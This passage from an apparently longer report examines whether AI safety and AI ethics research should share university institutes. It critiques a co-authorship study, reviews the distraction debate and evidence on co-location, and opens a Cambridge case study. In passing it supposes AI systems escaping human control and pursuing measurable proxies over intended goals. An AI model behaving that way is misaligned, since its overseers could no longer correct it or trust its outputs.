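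Most of that concentration has little to do with the two fields, as their own random comparisons show. When they kept the network and dealt out the field labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. When they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to, the figure was 38.3%. Any network with a few very busy authors sends most of its paths through them, and the real labels add only about five percentage points. For the top 5% of authors the gap is smaller still, 88.1% against 86.4%. (The paper's abstract credits 5% of papers with this share, but the figures are for authors.)

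They then removed the busiest authors and reported that the connections between the fields collapsed much faster than in the random comparisons, but their figures do not support this. With 200 authors removed, the top 5% carried 50.8% of the paths, down from 88.1%. The share fell further in both comparisons, to 47.5% under random labels and 18.3% in the rewired network. Another result from the same exercise supports them better. Removing the 400 busiest authors raises homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, so cross-field links fall from 16.9% to 9.3% of the total. The busiest authors evidently provide a disproportionate share of the contact between the fields.

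Their last measure is the share of author pairs who can reach each other within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Safety to safety | Ethics to ethics | Safety to ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of cross-field pairs of authors can reach each other, compared with 21.5% if field labels were assigned at random. (Cross-field links also happen to make up 16.9% of all links.) The gap is real but modest, and part of it arises because AI ethics authors are loosely connected to one another. At five steps, they are closer to safety authors than to each other, as one might expect of a field spread over several disciplines. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer statistically significant.

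### Half of the regular authors work on both

Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 (51.0%) count as mixed, 1,233 as pure safety and 1,003 as pure ethics. That is hard to reconcile with two fully separate communities, so it matters how Roytburg and Miller treated the links of mixed authors.

They describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who are "exclusively focused" on one field or the other, but under their own definitions it can't be. An author is pure safety only if every keyword in all their papers came from the safety list, and pure ethics is defined the same way. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, every keyword in it would have to come from both lists. No such link can exist, so homophily among pure authors would be 100%.

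The network must therefore include mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they classified them, but their three homophily figures, and those they give after each removal of authors, fit two groups exactly. They most likely put each mixed author in the field that supplied most of that person's keywords. If so, a "same-field" link may join two people who both publish on safety and ethics, and a "cross-field" link may join two people with nearly identical interests who fall on either side of the halfway mark.

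Roytburg and Miller also built a network that links papers when they share an author, and it looks much less divided. Homophily there is 71.2%, and fewer than half of the links involving a safety paper lead to another safety paper. Whenever a pure safety paper and a pure ethics paper are linked, somebody wrote both. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of unusual authors. Their explanation has some support, because safety papers look much more isolated when the most prolific authors are removed, but the group is not small, since it includes half the regular authors.

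The mixed label is also unreliable, because papers can easily get it by accident. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a fairness paper that mentions validating its results matches a safety keyword. Roytburg and Miller tried the lists on papers they had labelled by hand. The safety list caught 90.7% of the safety papers but also flagged 41.3% of the papers it should have ignored, and the ethics list caught 80% and wrongly flagged 56%. Gemini corrected many of these errors when it chose which papers to keep. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with 109 and 113 of them respectively. But the keywords still determined the split between safety and ethics, so both the 83.1% and the 51.0% depend on the less accurate of the two tools.

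Both random comparisons also fail to account for co-authors sharing at least one of the papers that determine their fields. Suppose every author has written two papers, one of them with a given colleague. A coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and another toss settles the field of any author with one of each. Nobody in this example prefers either field, yet 62.5% of the links between such colleagues would join people in the same field. The real share is also well above 62.5%, but 51% is too low a baseline. A comparison with two other neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and language processing, would help more, since people in any speciality mostly write with others in it.

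### The missing papers and workplaces

The dataset also leaves out much of what a university institute produces. It has no journal articles or preprints, so it misses most of the philosophers, lawyers and social scientists in AI ethics and most of the existential-risk researchers who write reports or work on philosophy and policy. The two dedicated ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, so at least 54% of the pure ethics papers came from elsewhere, nearly all from technical conferences. Only one of the eight headings in the safety list is about catastrophic and existential outcomes. The network therefore mostly shows whether computer scientists who work on jailbreaks write papers with computer scientists who work on bias.

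Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they left out preprints, because preprints are not reviewed and many would be counted twice when they later appeared at conferences. The omission could push the result either way. Philosophers often write alone, which would leave fewer links of any kind, while policy reports tend to have many authors from different backgrounds, which could add links.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew their safety papers from a wider range of sources, including the websites of laboratories and centres such as CSER, FHI and Mila. They found that abstracts in the two fields have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same. Even if the convergence is real, it would not refute the sceptics, because it could happen without the fields engaging with each other. Gyevnár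 and Kasirzadeh warn that fields which only share a venue may reinvent each other's concepts without citing the originals, which would also make their papers look more alike.

The study's most serious gap on the question of shared institutes is that it has no data on where authors work, so two authors in the same corridor look the same as two on different continents. Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide to separate conferences, funding streams and departments, as the sceptics do, but they recorded nothing about funding or departments. The 2026 conference version of *Mind the Gap!* links to the data and code, so somebody could add each author's employer and check whether cross-field links are more common between colleagues than between authors at different institutions. Until then, experiments on co-location are more direct evidence about the effects of sharing a building.

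Roytburg and Miller do not share the sceptics' pessimism. They want conferences with joint sessions, doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, and review panels drawn from both fields. They presented the work to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together, and they point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. That observation may be better evidence for the sceptics than the whole network, because even an organisation meant to combine the fields tends to separate them.

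### What sceptics should expect to find

If the sceptics are right, joint projects at a shared institute will be few, and about as common as they were before the fields came together. The co-authorship figures offer a crude benchmark. Roughly one link in six in the wider network crosses between the fields, so an institute with the same share has added nothing, even if its annual report lists a dozen joint papers. On the sceptics' view, the joint work should also depend on a few people, which is easy to check by removing the projects that involve the two or three most frequent names and counting the rest.

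Research on AI safety suggests that a few individuals can connect universities and companies without the institutions merging. *What holds AI safety together?* maps co-authorship in about 200 safety papers. Academics and company researchers form distinct clusters, but over 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. A small group with several affiliations holds that network together, and many of its members moved between universities and companies in mid-career. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference abstract by sociologists, likewise attributes the connection between universities and companies to individuals with "hybrid credentials".

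That gives sceptics a reason to take shared appointments more seriously than shared buildings, although they should expect to find few such appointments. They would also expect the holders' later papers to lean towards whichever field is more likely to hire them, because the holders must eventually apply for a job in one field or the other. If the holders instead keep publishing in both fields and then move to permanent jobs that value both, the sceptics are wrong about how careers keep the fields separate.

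In teaching, proponents of this view would expect separate degrees, or one degree in which students choose a field through optional modules, because each department will protect the material its discipline expects graduates to know. Cambridge's separate degrees fit that prediction at first sight. A compulsory course that staff from both fields teach together would count against it, especially if the course continued after its designers left.

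## The case for keeping the fields apart

The sceptics expect a shared institute to change little, whereas a third group expects the stronger field in it to take over the weaker. People in both fields hold versions of this view, though nearly all of them were arguing about headlines, laws, grants or the meaning of the word "safety" rather than university institutes. Applying their complaints to institutes is an inference that some of them would reject.

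### Finite attention and money

In May 2023 more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues replied in the *Noema* essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that prioritising this risk would do harm. Three of the four work at Mila and the fourth at Google.

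Richards and colleagues, like Brookings, start from limited resources, including the number of laws a government can pass in a year. They argue that attention to extinction therefore takes away from work on surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They think this is a bad trade-off because extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely. AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs, so they argue that a system would need a fully automated economy before it could do without people, who would have many chances to notice and intervene. They compare the risk to that from asteroids, which have caused extinctions before but on which society spends little.

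The first half of the argument can be true without the second. If AI might escape human control fairly soon, moving money towards that problem is good planning, and calling it a distraction assumes what needs to be shown. Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date, such as the failure of 2023 AI models at causal reasoning.

Richards and colleagues' best example of conflicting policy goals is a ban on releasing powerful models openly. The ban might help to stop a system from spreading beyond human control, but it would also make AI harder for outsiders to inspect and might protect monopolies. Two colleagues from the same institute could give a minister opposite advice about it. Still, Richards and colleagues want some existential-risk research to continue, and expect work on detecting manipulative behaviour to produce useful results soon. They object to the priority existential-risk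 research gets, and could accept an institute that employed a few people to do it.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) made a peer-reviewed version of the argument from bioethics in *AI and the falling sky*. They argue that extinction makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight, and that technology executives have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates on AI ethics, because their companies profit from AI. But they end by recommending a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside other concerns, which seems to favour a shared institute.

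### The donors and their ideas

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias and the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), objects to the funders of existential-risk research as well as its topics. In 2023 she discussed the subject with the philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the movement they both criticise. In the transcript, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalls that ten years earlier she could ignore people who wanted to save humanity from superintelligence, because they were on the fringe. They had since moved to the forefront of AI funding, and she felt they were "actually preventing me from doing my job".

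Gebru also argues that rich donors like these ideas because of what they require. Under them, a billionaire should spend money and intellect on saving humanity, but need not give up his fortune or deal with the people he is exploiting. Her example was Elon Musk, whose company faced a racial discrimination case over the treatment of its workers. She said that this becomes a small concern from the perspective of the far future.

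In a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises, Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the movement has kept many of the eugenicists' prejudices, and that its talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability. On this view, an ethics scholar who shares an institute with longtermists makes an objectionable ideology look like ordinary scholarship.

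In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but complained that its hype "steers the discourse to the risks of imagined 'powerful digital minds'", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. The four disowned the letter in public, which would be harder to do if it came from colleagues in the same centre.

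The historical argument is limited, because an idea with ugly origins can still be true, and people can worry about losing control of AI without accepting any of the seven movements. Gebru herself says that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton came from outside them. But her objection to the donors does not depend on the history, because a donor who pays for posts influences what people study whether or not the donor's beliefs are correct.

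Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that genuine dialogue between the two fields is impossible while one side reasons as some longtermists do, ranking causes by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Torres quotes an estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> possible future people, against 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty. On that estimate, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 10<sup>18</sup>, far less than anyone could measure, would be worth 10<sup>40</sup> future lives, and nothing an AI ethics colleague proposed for people alive today could compete.

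Few existential-risk researchers need the calculation, though, because, as Price points out, the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. If that figure were right and the outcome killed everyone, the expected loss would be about 400 million of the people now alive, without counting future generations. The question is then whether 5% is reasonable, which colleagues can at least argue about with evidence. Müller and Spielkamp think it is not, because polling experts about an unprecedented event collects opinions and gives no information about frequencies.

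### Testing the distraction premise

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms can mean several things, for example that it increases hype and investment. For each such effect, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses whether talk of extinction caused it and, if so, whether it would draw effort away from present harms. Investment did rise after 2022, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both investors and people worried about extinction.

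In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested one meaning of the distraction claim. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the answers.

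Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how great their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines would lower the ratings of immediate harms.

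| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase in the first study is clearly significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The only result that fits the distraction hypothesis, a fall of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). It did not recur in the third, larger study, whose published figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points was unlikely on any of the ten-point scales. Some of the difference may be because the second study asked each person about one immediate harm and the third asked about all of them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude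 that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful claim than their title.

Some readers drew much broader conclusions from the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post by a commentator worried about extinction, treats it as showing that the distraction claim in general "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, describes it more narrowly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

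The narrower reading is right, because a participant can rate both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a panel with £1 million cannot give the full amount to both. The experiments also included rankings, which force a choice, but the main text of the article reports only ratings. Moreover, a few donors, deans and grant panels set research budgets, and they may care about things that a sample of the public does not.

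Budget data could settle whether existential-risk research takes money from AI ethics if they showed where the money would otherwise have gone. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research, but a large sum for one field does not mean that the other lost it. A donor who cares only about extinction would probably have given the same money to another existential-risk group. AI ethics is more likely to lose resources that the university itself controls. If the university matches the donor's gift, or provides doctoral places, rooms and a director's time, it takes these from other work, which might be AI ethics.

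Brauner and Chan, who had helped to collect signatures for the 2023 statement, replied to the distraction argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, 2023). They argue that present harms and extinction have the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to build systems that reliably do what people intend. For instance, a hospital system meant to direct care to those who needed it most used past spending as a measure of need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. Alignment researchers fear that more powerful systems will also pursue what they can measure instead of what people intend. Another cause is competition, which pushes companies to release products before checking them.

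Brauner and Chan propose four remedies that serve both fields: democratic control over computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and much more public money for safety and social research outside companies. The last would ease the competition for budgets if governments paid for it, but the others would not. Shared goals also don't answer Gebru, who would still want to know who was choosing the projects.

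### Who gets to define safety

The two fields also compete over the word "safety". Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, wrote *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) in *Science*. They noted that AI companies were apparently investing heavily in safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda attracting this money could not deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people, companies and laws around it.

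A warehouse's managers might use software to watch every worker all day, and the software might do exactly what they intend. An engineer who checks only whether the system follows its operator's wishes will find nothing wrong with it. A sociotechnical researcher would ask who chose the goal and what the workers can do about it.

Lazar and Nelson want safety research to include social questions from the start, not to separate the fields. Their criticism applies to institutes where engineers set the agenda before ethicists arrive. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) saw the same problem in government. Vice President Kamala Harris's November 2023 speech listed threats to individuals and communities beside threats to humanity, but Chen, policy director of the research group Data & Society, thought it still framed policy around the idea of "safe AI".

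Existential-risk advocates have the opposite complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superhuman AI, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and need different names. He suspects that people who work on bias are widening the word "safety" to kill off work on extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made the milder point that people should name the particular problem they mean. If "safety" comes to include the ethnic mix of AI-generated pictures, conservatives may also dismiss all safety work as "woke AI", including work on biological weapons.

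Nelson replied that the word had always covered many harms, and that several of them, such as fraud against older people, worried both American parties. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines between them. A university could satisfy Yudkowsky and Aguirre fairly easily by keeping two names inside one institute.

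### The case for independence

A more serious argument from the existential-risk side is that unusual questions need protection from ordinary academic standards. Sandberg writes that FHI tried to shield its researchers from pressure to meet those standards, so that neglected topics could grow in a "greenhouse" until other people could take them over. When funding was short, staff had to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarship, and FHI had to choose some recruits with that in mind.

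Sandberg describes pressure from academic funders, established disciplines and, at the end, the faculty that closed the institute, but not from ethicists. FHI developed inside and alongside Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which Sandberg calls a natural ally, and the two shared offices in FHI's early years.

Adrian Currie, a philosopher who worked at CSER, gives a theoretical reason for protecting existential-risk research. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, he distinguishes "cold" searches, in which researchers try small variations on what they already know, from "hot" ones, in which they jump to distant possibilities. He thinks science rewards cold searches, but studying existential risks requires hot ones because the risks are complex and mostly without precedent.

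A model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman suggests a benefit from keeping researchers apart. Scientists in the model choose between two gambling machines without knowing which pays better. If everyone can see everyone else's results, a lucky run on the worse machine may persuade them all to play it, and nobody plays the other one for long enough to discover the mistake. If each scientist sees only a few colleagues' results, some will keep playing the unpopular machine. Existential-risk researchers who worked every day alongside people from a larger, better-established field might similarly give up a strange question too early.

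One drawback in the model is that scattered groups take longer to learn which machine is better. Currie also shows that cautious people can explore widely as a group if they start from very different assumptions, which is a reason to mix disciplines. In a related book chapter, Currie calls for research on existential risk to be multidisciplinary and pluralistic.

Price's account of the *Challenger* disaster fits the independence argument better than it fits his own conclusion that a single community should take in both short-term and long-term risks. On the evening before the Space Shuttle launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster seals warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Their managers first recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. The shuttle exploded the next day, killing all seven crew. Price draws the lesson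 that people who warn of rare disasters will often be unwelcome, partly because others in the organisation resent the attention and resources they get, and that managers should not be able to override them. The director of a shared institute, who has to keep the peace between two fields, could be in much the same position as those managers.

Existential-risk researchers might also soften their claims to get on with sceptical colleagues. This is plausible, but neither Price nor Sandberg reports a case of it. Sandberg's evidence is about researchers choosing safer topics, which is a different problem.

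### Which field would absorb the other

The two versions of this position lead to opposite predictions. On the AI ethics version, the share of posts and money for work on present harms would fall after a merger or a large gift for existential-risk research. Ethics scholars would supply examples for projects others had designed and say less in public about the institute's donors, and some would leave. On the existential-risk version, the research would drift towards whatever AI controversy was in the news. Appointment panels would prefer candidates with articles in established journals, and researchers with the most unusual questions would go to non-profits or companies.

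The argument has two versions, one in which existential-risk research crowds out AI ethics and one in which the reverse happens. Almost any shift in a centre's research would therefore seem to confirm one of them, unless supporters say beforehand which field is stronger at a given university. Funding and posts are the best guide to that. If the argument is right, AI ethics should shrink where donors worried about extinction pay for most of the work, and existential-risk research should stay small or disappear at Stanford's HAI, whose leaders put present harms first. Both versions would be less plausible if each field kept its staff and topics for several years after joining, particularly if one received a large gift and the other's budget did not fall.

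An institute could try to prevent either outcome by giving each field its own budget and appointment panel. But this would take away most of the director's power to reserve money and posts for work that needs both fields, and the case for a shared institute is strongest where the director has that power.

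## What studies of shared buildings and research centres predict

Each position on shared institutes includes a guess about what researchers do once a university puts them together. Economists and sociologists have studied this in other fields, mostly medicine and the natural sciences, and their results give a rough idea of what a typical shared institute achieves.

An institute can help people meet colleagues they would otherwise have missed, start a first project with them, and keep working together afterwards. It may do well at one of these and badly at another. A list of joint papers does not show which of these the institute helped with, and some of the papers may come from people who would have written together anyway.

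### Laboratories that had to move

In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) used laboratory moves at the Jussieu university campus in Paris to study whether sharing a building leads to joint research. France banned asbestos from public buildings in 1996, and the campus was full of it. From 1997 a separate public body cleared the asbestos in five waves over 17 years, moving laboratories at short notice and giving them little say over their new neighbours.

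An ordinary campus is a poor place to study whether sharing a building leads labs to collaborate, because universities tend to house related groups together. Catalini took 39,527 papers that Jussieu's labs published between 1980 and 2010 and determined, for each pair of labs in each year, whether they shared a building and whether they published together. Lab moves brought 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248. Catalini compared each pair before and after the change, and with pairs whose situation had not changed.

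Labs that became neighbours were 3.5 times more likely to publish together, but before the move only about 0.4% of pairs did so in any given year. The move added about 1.5 percentage points. At the new rate, a typical pair would publish together in roughly one year out of fifty. The increase took two years or more to appear, so a new institute's first annual report is a bad guide to what it will achieve.

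Separated labs kept publishing together about as often as before, but their other papers gradually cited less of the same literature. Clancy, discussing the study in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, argues that being physically close matters a lot when people are forming a working relationship and much less afterwards.

Most of the increase came from labs that had worked on different topics and cited different papers. Catalini's explanation is that similar labs already hear about each other at conferences and in journals, while dissimilar labs need to be near each other for that to happen. This is encouraging for a shared institute, because AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly publish in different places. The estimated increase was 1.8 percentage points for labs with dissimilar keywords and 0.6 for labs with similar ones, but the evidence for a difference is thin because the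 margins of error are wide enough that the two groups may not differ.

Despite the new partnerships, the share of Jussieu's internal collaboration that took place between different labs fell by about two percentage points during the moves. Work with labs in the same building rose by 1.6 points, but work with labs elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7. Catalini suspects that labs kept more of their collaboration in-house because their new neighbours suited them less well than ones they would have chosen. A shared institute could similarly lead its members to write papers together that they would otherwise have written with people in other departments.

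The moves were not random, and an influential lab might have bargained for a good spot. But pairs of labs did not start collaborating more before they became neighbours, as they probably would have if they had arranged the moves to suit joint work. Catalini's data cover only published papers, so they leave out projects that failed.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes a randomised experiment at Harvard Medical School, which was offering $800,000 in small grants for new uses of medical imaging. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three identical evenings in early 2012, and the organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while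 the other half walked round, and then they swapped. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so people in different rooms missed only the chance to meet at the event.

Four weeks later, 0.28% of the pairs who had shared a room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of the pairs who had been in different rooms on the same evening. That is a 75% increase, but it is based on 19 pairs, when about 11 would have been expected without the session. Boudreau and colleagues give a range of 4% to 112% for the increase, which is significant at the 5% or the 10% level depending on the statistical model.

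Among pairs in the same clinical area, such as two cancer researchers, the session raised the chance of a joint application from 0.35% to 0.94%. It had no detectable effect on other pairs. This seems to contradict the Jussieu result, where dissimilar labs gained most. The difference may be due to time, since neighbouring labs at Jussieu had years to find a common interest, while the Harvard participants had an hour and a half and a deadline.

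The grant required at least two applicants, but in 148 of the 224 applications only one applicant had attended the session and any partners came from elsewhere. Having already written a paper together was by far the best predictor of applying together, with an association nearly a hundred times larger than the effect of the session.

Boudreau and colleagues did not follow the pairs beyond their applications, so the experiment shows that a short meeting can start a collaboration, but not that it leads to a paper or a second project. Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs no higher than other applications.

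### From a first project to a second

Dahlander and McFarland (2013), in *Ties That Last*, studied how research collaborations began and continued at Stanford between 1993 and 2007. They followed newly hired, untenured faculty, who had few or no earlier ties to Stanford colleagues, and examined which of more than five million possible partnerships led to a joint paper or grant application. They then examined which of those partnerships produced another. Their data covered 3,052 faculty members and their departments, research centres, publications, grant applications and doctoral committees.

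The table shows how sharing a department or a centre changed the odds of working together in a given year. The figures come from the models that account for lasting differences between individuals, such as how sociable they are. A figure of 2 means twice the odds.

| What the pair did | Same department | Same research centre |
|---|---|---|
| First joint paper | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| Another joint paper | 1.7 | 0.8, not significant |
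| First joint grant application | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Another joint grant application | 2.3 | 1.0, not significant |

Dahlander and McFarland found that sharing a centre about doubled the odds of two people doing a first project together but made no clear difference to the odds of a second. The result for second projects is uncertain because only about 3% of the publishing partnerships they tracked were between people in the same centre. For repeat papers, the data are consistent with odds from less than half as high to 1.7 times as high.

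Researchers who had written one paper together were more likely to write another if they had also applied for a grant together or sat on the same doctoral committee. The odds rose by a factor of about 2.5 with each additional kind of joint work. The number of citations to their first paper made no difference. It is therefore usual for two people in a shared institute to write one admired paper and then return to their own students and grants.

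Dahlander and McFarland say that many interdisciplinary partnerships never form, and that those that do form "often fall apart". They suggest that research centres may keep such partnerships going, but their own results on repeat projects do not show this. Their recommendation to combine grants, student supervision, teaching and publications is better supported. An institute can arrange these activities, but membership alone does not provide them.

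### Do centres create collaborators or attract them?

Part of the advantage of sharing a centre may come from plans people made before they joined. *The Semiformal Organization*, another study of Stanford, describes research initiatives as memberships that the university sponsors but people join voluntarily. Two newcomers who already plan to write together have a good reason to join the same centre. Dahlander and McFarland allowed for how sociable each person is, but this does not account for a plan that two people share. Their figure of 2.5 for a first joint paper therefore probably overstates the centre's own effect.

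In *Superstars in the making?*, Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues (2018) used Stanford records from 1993 to 2014 to try to distinguish centres attracting productive faculty from centres making faculty more productive. They looked at whether people weakly or strongly affiliated with an interdisciplinary centre in one year did more in the next, as measured by publications, grants, inventions, students, awards, media mentions and other outcomes. Centres attracted faculty who were already productive, and those people then became even more active. The gains were larger than those from departments or from older arrangements such as joint and courtesy appointments.

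This is the strongest evidence here that a centre benefits its members, but it mostly concerns how much work they do, not whom they do it with. A philosopher who joined a centre and then wrote twice as many papers with other philosophers would count as a success. One of the measures, a person's position in the university's network of collaborators, also improves when they work with more people from their own field. The two Stanford studies are not independent, since Linus Dahlander and Daniel McFarland worked on both and drew on the same project's data.

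An institute may attract people who would have collaborated anyway, so measuring its effect requires estimating what its members would have done without it. Suppose ten ethicists and ten safety researchers join one, and their joint papers rise from two a year to five. Over the same period, the joint papers of twenty similar people who did not join rise from two a year to four, because the subject has become fashionable. The institute then accounts for about one of its members' three extra papers, or less if their output was already rising faster than the others' before they joined. The best comparison group would be people who wanted to join but could not, such as applicants whom a panel narrowly rejected.

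Studies of a single centre often make claims that need this comparison. *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns*, about an American institute for mathematics and biology, reports that affiliates collaborated more, including with people they would not otherwise have met. The participants interviewed were those whose behaviour had changed most, so the interviews can help explain how a centre works when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

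Centres also differ. In case studies by Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland, scholars thought a centre's mission, building, leadership and organisation of tasks affected whether they were motivated to work together and felt included. An average across Stanford's centres could therefore hide the difference between a few that changed how people worked and many that did little more than run a mailing list.

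None of the five universities assigned its scholars to an institute by lottery. Cambridge comes closest to the Jussieu moves, because it brought whole centres together in 2023, but two of them had already shared an academic director, Huw Price. For the most part, the best available test is to check whether joint work began before the institute did and whether the people who did it already knew each other.

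### When colleagues disagree about what matters

Most researchers in these studies used different methods or studied different subjects but could agree on their goals. For example, a medical imaging expert and a cancer doctor both want to find tumours sooner. An AI ethics scholar and an existential-risk researcher may disagree about whether the other's problem deserves any funding, and none of the studies tested what happens when people with that kind of disagreement share a building.

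A shared building mainly helps people find out what their neighbours do. Some scholars in the two fields know little about each other's work, and the Jussieu result is a reason to hope that sharing a building would help them. But Timnit Gebru already knows the longtermist movement well, so working near longtermists would not resolve her objections to their ideas.

The Harvard result about clinical areas may be the most useful one here. The session helped people who worked on the same kind of disease, but it did no more for pairs of an imaging specialist and a clinician than for other pairs. Sharing a problem seems to have mattered more than having complementary skills. In AI, the equivalent of a shared disease might be auditing, which matters to both existential-risk and AI ethics researchers. If the result carries over, a shared institute should produce most of its joint work on a few such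 problems, and little between people whose only common subject is AI.

Counts of joint work would also miss any harm. Nearly all pairs of researchers produce nothing together in a given year, so if two colleagues came to dislike each other's field after sharing a kitchen, their count would stay at zero.

Co-authorship could also understate an institute's effect on philosophers, who may change each other's thinking through seminars or teaching without ever writing a paper together. Stark, Rambaran and McFarland point out in *Meeting of Minds* that most studies of faculty networks leave out intellectual associations, such as shared ideas and research interests.

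### What to expect of the five universities

An institute with 20 people from each field has 400 pairs with one person from each. At the rate for Harvard participants who did not share a room, fewer than one of those pairs would apply for a given grant together. One session in the same room would raise that to about one. If years in the same building multiplied the original rate by 3.5, as the moves did for labs at Jussieu, a little over two pairs would apply together. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different settings, and because the people at Harvard wanted the same grant and worked in related areas. An institute whose members disagree about priorities could produce fewer joint applications without being badly run.

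Second projects should be even rarer, unless something besides centre membership connects the two researchers. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the studies directly varied money or posts. Stanford colleagues were more likely to keep collaborating if they shared a department, which is usually where their pay and promotion are decided, but also where they share training and students. Catalini warns that unless incentives change too, scientists will work first where it is easiest to find partners and run projects, usually within their own field.

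The five universities should therefore have some new ties between researchers in the two fields, but few of these ties should last unless the two researchers also share a grant, a post or students.

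## Cambridge: two centres joined in one institute

Cambridge has gone further than the other four universities in joining the two fields. Its Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) contains the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), where one of the main programmes is about race, gender and colonialism in AI. The centres had worked together for years before the University put them in one institute in 2023, so they have had far longer than the about two years that neighbouring laboratories at Jussieu needed to produce joint work.

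### How CSER designed a second centre

CFI began as a CSER proposal. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a new centre on AI. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, had helped develop the proposal. In his announcement, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015), he said the centre would have the long-term safe development of AI "at its core" but a wider remit than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. His example of a near-term problem was lethal autonomous weapons. Neither his announcement nor the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* mentions race, gender or discrimination.

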